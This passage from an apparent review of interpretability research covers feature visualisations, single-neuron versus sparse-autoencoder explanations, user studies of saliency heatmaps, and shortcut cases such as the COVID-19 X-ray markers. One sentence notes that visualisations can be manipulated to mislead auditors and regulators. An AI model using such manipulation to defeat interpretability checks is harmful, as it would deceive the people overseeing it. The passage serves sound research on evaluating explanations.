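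A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who were familiar with this kind of network and people who weren't, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. When participants saw only one reference image instead of several, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Many publications show a single image per unit, so their readers' accuracy may be closer to these lower figures.

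These accuracies are close to an upper limit, because the researchers took the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Participants could also succeed by noticing a general theme. If every reference image contains a dog, a participant can pick the photograph of a dog without knowing which part of the dog activates the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set a harder task, using the same network. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that excited the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each one type of reference image. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images, 66 to 67% with real photographs and other kinds of picture, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the version that hid less of the main object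 would have given 63%.

People scored about seven percentage points higher with the visualisations than without them. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The use of squares may explain some of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the feature that matters, and people tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect. Even so, most participants who had seen what a unit generally responds to could not reliably tell which part of a particular image it was responding to.

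Fel and colleagues gave a similar task to 174 people for three networks, but used output units instead of units in the middle of the network. The activation of an output unit is the class score, so participants were predicting how a change to the image would affect the model's output. They chose correctly significantly more often with MACO images than with images from the 2017 method. Their results with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from those with no pictures. This is the best evidence that optimised images can help with newer networks. But none of the groups saw real photographs, which are much easier to produce and had worked at least about as well as optimised images in both earlier studies.

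### A different path through the network

People might also read an optimised image correctly and still learn little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked whether the two kinds of image activate the same units. They optimised images for output classes of Inception V1, such as "cat", and compared the activations in each earlier layer with those for photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 as similar as photographs of different classes.

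The similarity was around 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where an image optimised for "cat" had no more in common with cat photographs than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in small details such as colour and texture, but they expected more agreement in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. Their main check covered one network and one visualisation method, so newer methods might do better.

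They also proved that these visualisations can't guarantee predictions about a unit unless the user already knows a great deal about it. Suppose a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and a reader has the exact images that produce the two extremes. One unit might give 0.9 for every hazy lung, while another might give 0.1 for every lung except the optimised image, yet both could have the same visualisation. For a new X-ray, the reader can do no better than guess 0.5, which is sure to be within 0.5 of the true activation, and they could make that guess without seeing the images.

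The proof applies to neural networks in general, and even to much simpler functions, such as those that only rise as their inputs rise. Full guarantees exist for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. A user who knows that the activation changes only slowly from one image to another can at least tell whether it will be nearer its maximum or its minimum.

This is a worst-case result, like the theorem on heatmaps by Bilodeau and colleagues. The participants' 82% score shows that optimised images do carry information about real units. But that score is an average over units, so someone looking at one picture can't tell whether it describes its unit well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to come up with ideas about a network, not to confirm those ideas, and always combining the images with other methods.

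Activation visualisations can mislead auditors and regulators. Someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated to how it processes ordinary images, while barely changing its accuracy. Galleries of real images can also be manipulated.

### Whether a unit has one meaning

A visualisation is easiest to read if the unit responds to one kind of thing. One unit in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic, and for years most researchers attributed their mixed responses to superposition. On this view, a network that has to represent more patterns than it has units spreads each pattern over several units, so each unit takes part in several unrelated patterns. A visualisation of such a unit may show a confusing mixture of these patterns, or only the strongest one.

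Many researchers therefore turned from single neurons to combinations of them. Dictionary learning, which includes the popular sparse autoencoders, describes a layer's activations as a sum of recurring combinations. Suppose haze activates two neurons equally, written (1, 1), and rib edges activate only the first neuron, written (1, 0). An X-ray with activations of 3 and 2 then contains two parts haze and one part rib edge, because 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (3, 2). A gallery for the first neuron would mix haze and ribs, but a gallery for the combination (1, 1) should show mainly haze.

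Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared the two kinds of gallery in experiments with 481 people, using real images and a task like that of Borowski and colleagues. Participants could sometimes answer by elimination, for example by seeing that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys, so in two of the three experiments the researchers chose contrasting images of similar subjects. In those two experiments, accuracy was 85.1% for combinations and 76.2% for single neurons in one network, and 81.5% and 77.1% in another.

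The advantage may partly be due to how Colin and colleagues chose the combinations. For each neuron, they extracted ten combinations from the images that activated it most and tested only the one that was most often the strongest. The comparison therefore doesn't show how easy the other nine were to understand. Still, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also found an advantage for combinations in another image classifier, AlexNet. Explanations based on principal components, the combinations along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

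*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including its author, had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

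Many functions that seemed unrelated had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

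The experiments with pictures by Borowski, Zimmermann, Geirhos and their colleagues all used Inception V1. In the essay, Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in that network's late layers largely to flaws in its design. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. People might therefore do better with pictures from such a network, but testing this would take a new experiment, and its results would have little bearing on the older kinds of network that many products still use.

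In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic defended neurons in a different way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's calculation, not only what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

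A gallery of the texts that activate this neuron would combine computer security with the Bible, and a reader would probably conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings. But it has the same effect on the output each time. Whether that amounts to one meaning is partly a matter of definition, since the security tool and the evangelist have little in common except their name. Activation visualisations show only a unit's inputs, so they can make it look incoherent even when its effect is consistent.

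The older and newer findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Colin and colleagues used image classifiers that are now fairly old, and asked whether people could see a common pattern in the images that excite a neuron. Cammarata mostly judged strong activations in recent language models, and Shone and Dunlap judged effects. The new results make single neurons a more promising starting point than they seemed in 2023, but don't show that a non-expert would understand a neuron from its picture.

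### Descriptions in words

If people struggle with pictures, software could instead describe each neuron in a sentence and test that description. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to experiment on neurons in a language model and write such descriptions. A second AI model then used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test because random text rarely relates to a neuron's topic, such as Colorado, so even a vague description would often be enough.

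In a harder test, researchers switched the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that the second model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions therefore contain information about what the neurons do. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic and that a neuron's important activations can have several functions.

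An AI model read the descriptions in these tests, so the results don't measure what people would understand. Fel and colleagues used measures that are further from understanding. They automatically scored MACO images by how closely they resembled photographs of the class and by whether other classifiers recognised them. Pictures that look sensible do well on both scores, but Fel and colleagues say that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. Colin and colleagues did test people, but they define interpretability as whether people can recognise a common visual pattern, which someone can do without knowing how the network uses it.

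### From a unit to one patient's result

Even a perfect description of a unit does not show whether the unit affected a particular decision. Suppose an X-ray network has one unit that responds to haze and another that responds to a marker printed by one hospital's machine, and each adds half its activation to the pneumonia score.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the haze unit | 4.0 | 0.2 |
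| Contribution of the haze unit | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Activation of the marker unit | 0 | 3.8 |
| Contribution of the marker unit | 0 | 1.9 |
| Pneumonia score | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The visualisation of the haze unit is the same for both patients. It would fairly explain patient A's result, but it would look just as convincing next to patient B's, even though nearly all of patient B's score came from the marker. The same problem would arise if a bank showed a refused applicant a clear description of a unit that had barely been active for that application.

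Colin and colleagues multiplied activations by gradients to check that the neurons and combinations of neurons in their experiments influenced the networks' outputs. They averaged the results over the 300 images that activated each one most strongly, so the check shows that a neuron or combination can influence the output, but not how much it does so for an image outside that group.

Software can calculate how much each unit contributed to the model's output for a given image, then show pictures only for the units that contributed most. Fel and colleagues similarly combine MACO with a method that splits a network's activations into concepts and locates each concept in the image, so users see both the pattern and its position. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use gradients to trace contributions from neuron to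 neuron, and find that neurons give as compact an account as sparse autoencoders. However, contributions calculated from gradients share the weaknesses of gradient heatmaps, including saturation.

The number of units is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, applied the same limit to 23 language models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

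Nobody could read 286,000 descriptions, but explaining one answer may take far fewer, because that figure covers everything that goes into predicting a token, including grammar and spelling. Readers can judge a display that shows only five units if they know how much of the score those five account for. If the five clearest units account for a fifth of a loan applicant's score, their descriptions could all be accurate and the applicant would still not know the main reason for the refusal.

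As with attention heads, the most direct way to check whether a unit affected a decision is to switch it off and run the model again on the same patient or applicant. But an unchanged result doesn't prove that the unit played no part. Shone and Dunlap found that a language model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

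## Whether heatmaps help people predict a model's decisions

Researchers have run many forward simulation experiments to test whether heatmaps help people predict a model's output on new inputs. The gains range from nothing to about 20 percentage points.

Hase and Bansal (2020) separated forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same distinction. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input, such as whether a network will output "pneumonia" for the next patient's chest X-ray. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. For example, they might predict whether the network would still output "pneumonia" for the same patient if the tube across the lung were missing. A doctor looking at a red patch may care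 more about the counterfactual question, but most of the experiments below test forward simulation.

### How people read the colours

To predict a model's decisions from a heatmap, people first have to read its colours as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colour didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

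People rated darker words as more important to the model, and colour had by far the strongest effect. But they also gave higher ratings to longer words of the same shade (up to about eight letters), to words in shorter sentences, and to strongly positive or negative words. Length may matter because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Schuff and colleagues suspect that emotional words got higher ratings because people partly rated how important the word would have been to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. If a model did rely on punctuation, such a reader would underestimate its importance even though the heatmap showed it.

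The effects of word and sentence length appeared again when 25 German speakers did a similar task. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), examined pairs such as "Tokyo marathon" and found that a word's neighbours also influence how important it seems.

When a heatmap is laid over a photograph, people tend to check whether the coloured area matches the object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) gave 90 people nine versions of each imperfect Grad-CAM heatmap, made with different display settings, and asked which ones captured an outlined object. People accepted maps that spilled over the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it, and they preferred maps with a sharp division between high and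 low scores. Their answers also depended on whether the display used continuous colours, contour lines or a plain mask. The same scores can therefore look like a good or a bad match depending on display settings unrelated to the model.

A heatmap that closely matches an object can also mislead people about the model's output. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a heatmap covers a beagle well enough that the viewer expects the model to output "beagle", but the model outputs "grass".

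Better colours may not solve these problems. *See What I Mean?* describes a test of three colour scales with 455 people, some of whom had visual impairments. Those with impairments performed about as well as the others but were less confident, and a scale designed for colour-blind readers did not close that gap in confidence. Across all participants, average accuracy was 51.4%, hardly better than guessing, while average confidence was 73%. Participants recognised 69.6% of the positive cases but only 33.2% of the negative ones. When people learn so little from a heatmap, whatever its colours, an experiment is unlikely to show that one colour scale works better than another.

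### An experiment with a known rule

If people fail to predict a real classifier's output, the cause could be either the heatmap or the reader. With photographs, people can also ignore the heatmap and still predict the output, by recognising a cat and guessing that the classifier will too. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using artificial data and a simulated classifier.

Each input was a curve that varied randomly over 200 points in time. The researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere along it. Curves with an added peak belonged to class A, and those with an added valley to class B. The random part of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one by eye. The heatmap showed them where it was, but they still had to look at the curve under the colour to see whether it went up or down, much as a doctor has to look at the lung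 under the red patch.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw heatmaps of only one quality. For one group, the highlighting was exactly on the peak or valley. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the classifier's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout.

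| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance = 0.5) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Some participants worked out how to use the heatmap and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well.

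Accuracy clearly fell when overlap was reduced from 100% to 70%, but it is uncertain whether it fell at 85%, where the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of nearly 2. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more, but accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

When asked what the classifier used, 12 of the 23 people who did well with perfect highlighting named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have understood more than they could put into words, since the curves were abstract and unfamiliar. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas. They may not have realised that they had to look at the curve under the colour.

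People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they predicted the AI's decisions. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average was barely above chance. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed.

Because every group saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show how much better people did than they would have done with none. It also can't separate two reasons for the poor results at 70% and 55%. The shifted highlighting may have contained too little usable information, or it may have drawn people's attention to the wrong part of the curve. Real heatmaps have other faults too, such as scattered patches, and real models can make mistakes and use many cues at once. The simulated classifier was always right and used one rule that fits in a sentence. Even so, more than half the people with perfect heatmaps fell short of 80%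 accuracy. (The random bumps could partly mask a peak or valley, so a perfect score may not have been possible.)

### Cats, wolves, leaves and foxes

Experiments with real classifiers are less tidy, but they compare people who saw heatmaps with people who didn't. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in another seven. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples, but never for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

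Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Both groups did worse than if they had always answered "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be correct in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in 42.9%. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, which appear to describe only the participants who saw heatmaps. If so, almost all the heatmaps' benefit came from photographs that the network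 got wrong, but the researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare these cases.

The heatmaps also changed what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of these features were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People who saw heatmaps mentioned backgrounds and colours less often. That could be a mistake if the network responds to the contrast or lighting of the whole photograph, which a heatmap can't assign to any one place.

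*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger study, with 1,150 participants and three tasks. In the first task, the network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

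In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They saw heatmaps only while studying. Otherwise, if heatmaps for the two classes looked different, people could have worked out the answer from the heatmap without learning anything about the model. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the network. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for these two groups and for three of the six heatmap methods.

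| What participants saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's decisions on huskies and wolves by 21 percentage points, because the heatmaps highlighted the snow and so gave people a simple rule to follow. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad added almost 10 points for leaves. No method helped for foxes, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The unrelated maps made little difference in the first two tasks, so the gains there did not come merely from people paying more attention when they saw an extra picture.

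Colin and colleagues chose the animal images so that the network was wrong on half of them. Participants therefore could not score well just by naming the animal themselves. This made it easier to see what the heatmaps contributed, but few people would use a classifier that was wrong so often. With an accurate classifier, a user could predict most outputs by recognising the animal, so a heatmap would add much less.

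### Which tasks benefit

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, and 30% found some harm. The percentages overlap because one study can report all three. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

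The kind of task mattered more than the kind of heatmap. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks about the image, such as naming the bird in a photograph with the AI's help. Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI, but no study that asked people to predict the AI's output found a consistent benefit. Heatmaps helped people notice that a model relied on a shortcut, or learn how it told unfamiliar categories apart, as with the leaves. They did not help people understand why a model confused similar categories, and Shen and Huang (2020) found that they made people worse at predicting such errors.

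The effect of heatmaps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they mostly helped when its output was wrong. Müller relates this to a proposal by Yang and colleagues that people expect an AI to find an image easy if they find it easy themselves, and that a strange heatmap corrects this expectation. In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. Highlighting the correct feature can help someone identify a bird, but a heatmap shown with a wrong answer may lead them to accept it.

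In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), participants saw an image, the AI's label and a heatmap, and decided whether the label was correct. According to Müller, heatmaps did not improve their decisions about everyday objects, probably because participants could already recognise the objects. Heatmaps had no overall effect for dog breeds either, and made people less accurate on images altered to fool the classifier. Müller suspects that people who didn't know the breeds accepted the AI's label.

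In HIVE, a set of tests that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of the categories in this way. They saw an image and four possible answers, each with its own heatmap and a label such as "class 1" instead of a name. They were right more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. But only the heatmaps distinguished the four answers, so this is weak evidence that heatmaps would help someone who could see the names. The heatmaps for right and wrong answers also looked almost identical, and participants accepted many wrong answers.

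Heatmaps did consistently help with one kind of task about the image: learning to classify images without the AI. In two studies, people who saw heatmaps as feedback during training did better on a later test. The heatmap draws the learner's attention to a detail, much as the overlay on the pacemakers did. For this purpose, the detail has to actually distinguish the categories, but whether the network used it matters less.

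Müller also looked at 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. The ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76% of them. Researchers proposing the alternative ran some of these studies, so the figure may overstate how often the alternatives do better.

### Are the heatmaps not faithful enough?

Unfaithful heatmaps could explain the weak results. In the experiment with curves, moving the highlighting by less than a third of its width brought most people close to chance. But methods with better faithfulness scores don't necessarily help people more. Colin and colleagues found no positive relationship between a method's score on the deletion test and how much it helped participants. The methods that helped least on huskies and leaves were among those with the best scores.

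Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three ways of choosing a heatmap method: asking people what they think of it, measuring how well they perform tasks with it, and calculating mathematical scores. They assigned each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at heatmaps for three photographs of one class and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They then judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

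| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result on mathematical measures (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A developer's choice of method would therefore depend on the measure. No method stood out in the ratings, people performed best with Grad-CAM, and guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures. Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for single photographs only its lead over LIME was statistically significant. Guided backpropagation's top score is odd, since those measures include faithfulness and its pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

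People did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, but the study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether any of the three helped. Participants may have predicted much of the classifier's behaviour from the photographs alone, for example by expecting it to make mistakes on dark or cluttered ones.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people made better estimates for classes where more of the colour fell on the object. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, they made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps changed more in response to small changes in the image, which developers usually regard as a fault. There were only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced either result.

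### Where without what

Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed with foxes because they show where the network found its evidence but not what it found. This matters most when the important regions of the two classes look alike, as the ears of two kinds of fox might. But snow and grass are easy to tell apart once the viewer knows where to look.

To test this, the researchers used software to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox heatmaps had high similarity whichever method produced them. This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence comes from three tasks that also differed in other ways, including the networks used and how familiar people were with the subject. A direct test would keep the network and images the same and tell only some participants what the network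 had detected in the coloured region.

Müller's review includes a study of a task in which people mainly needed to know where to look. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players heatmaps of the board to help them choose a move. One kind of heatmap helped them choose better moves, but two others led to worse ones, and players tended to overlook important pieces that a heatmap didn't highlight.

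### Tasks people can already do

A heatmap also can't add much if people already know what it shows. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested this with a program that detects vehicles in traffic scenes. They showed 68 young adults which vehicles the program had found, which it had missed, and where it had reported a vehicle by mistake. Half also saw heatmaps.

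Both groups became better at predicting the program's false alarms. They also improved on a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether covering part of a vehicle with coloured noise would change the program's output. The heatmaps made no detectable difference to either result. Qi and colleagues concluded from eye-tracking data that people were already looking at the features that influenced the program's outputs, so seeing those outputs was enough for them to improve.

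Neither group became better at telling which vehicles the program would miss, which a driver relying on it would particularly want to know. Heatmaps are poorly suited to this task because they typically highlight little or nothing for an object the program did not detect, so they don't show what evidence was missing. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed the same problem with missed cats and horses.

Prior knowledge can explain why heatmaps add little in traffic scenes or with everyday objects, but not why many people still failed with the curves, where they had only the heatmap and the practice rounds to guide them.

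### Too little training?

Those people may have needed more help. Participants in these experiments usually have only minutes to learn how to use a heatmap. Colin and colleagues gave them 15 images to study, and half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished the whole experiment in just over 12 minutes. Someone who used the software every day would have far more practice.

But more practice of the same kind may not be enough. With perfect highlighting, average accuracy on the practice curves was reliably above chance by the seventh curve, which suggests that some people understood the task early. Many others still didn't understand it by the end, even though they had seen the right answer 20 times. Kares and colleagues gave their participants written instructions, screened out anyone who twice failed questions about them, and worked through two examples. Afterwards, 96% agreed that they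 understood well how to use the heatmaps, but even the best group then misjudged 37% of the photographs.

More specific instructions might work better. The 23 people who described only the coloured areas might have done well if someone had told them to look at the shape of the curve underneath. Neither study compared different instructions, so this is a guess.

Knowledge of the subject could help too. A botanist who sees colour along the edge of a leaf knows which kinds of edge distinguish plant families, and so can better guess what the network detected. But the same knowledge could mislead the botanist into supplying a good botanical reason that the network never used, as Schuff and colleagues' participants did with emotional words. The experiments so far don't show which effect is stronger, because only about 9% of the studies in Müller's review involved experts in the subject of the images.

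## Whether heatmaps help developers and users find a model's flaws

Heatmaps have worked best at exposing shortcuts. In the prediction experiments, Grad-CAM helped people most when a network told wolves from huskies by the snow. Researchers also found several well-known faults by noticing colour in an unexpected part of a heatmap, then confirmed each one by changing images and running the model again.

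### A tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of program, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Averaged over 20 kinds of object, the neural network was clearly better, with a precision score of 72.1% against 60.0%. For horses, the two were almost level at 81.6% and 80.5%, so no one would have suspected a flaw from the scores alone.

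The LRP heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the older classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers checked the photographs and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed them before.

To confirm that the older classifier relied on the tag highlighted in the heatmap, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the older classifier's answer changed to "horse".

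Researchers call this kind of model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on its questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

### Snow behind the wolves

The husky example is even better known, but in that case the researchers created the fault themselves to find out whether other people would spot it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When they tried it on 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

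"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs of huskies and wolves with a classifier's answers, which were wrong for one husky in snow and one wolf without snow. After they saw the same photographs with LIME heatmaps, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

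Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the photographs a second time, because no group looked again without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that the classifier was very simple and had an obvious bias. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw a heatmap.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a real decision, and its participants were not machine-learning experts. It used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first had learned to use author names and message headers, while the researchers had removed many such cues from the second's training data. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test and the second 88.6%, but on religious websites the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. A developer who relied on the standard test would have chosen the one that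 did worse on the websites.

Online workers who saw the most influential words in a few messages were good at picking the classifier that would work better in practice. Other workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of this, which took under 11 minutes in total, that classifier did much better at classifying websites. A highlighted author's name shows what evidence the classifier used, which a coloured patch on an image does not.

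### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

The most serious case involves networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, which many groups published early in the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The study appeared in a journal in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). One set of training data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The networks could use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut.

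An ordinary test first showed that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The heatmaps then suggested possible reasons. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body and differed in style between the sources. They highlighted image edges and shoulders too.

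DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Any edit can change a network's prediction, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the first image's odds as much as swapping the markers did, and only four raised the second image's odds more.

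They also trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The generator changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also often changed the markers and image borders. The altered images were more informative than the heatmaps because they showed what differed in those places.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such models should not be used in hospitals without explanations, because testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by detecting the patient's sex. The possibility of such shortcuts is the best argument for looking at heatmaps even when a model passes its tests, but patient sex would be much harder to recognise on a heatmap than a printed marker.

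Well-known cases in which heatmaps revealed a fault also can't show how often heatmaps do so, because a team that looks at heatmaps and misses a fault doesn't know it has a failure to report.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how often heatmaps miss a flaw by planting one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all the birds in their training images against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo in 97% of images with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heatmaps correctly highlighted them.

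Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers reversed the labels of 10% of the training images, the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much the same as one from a network trained on the correct label.

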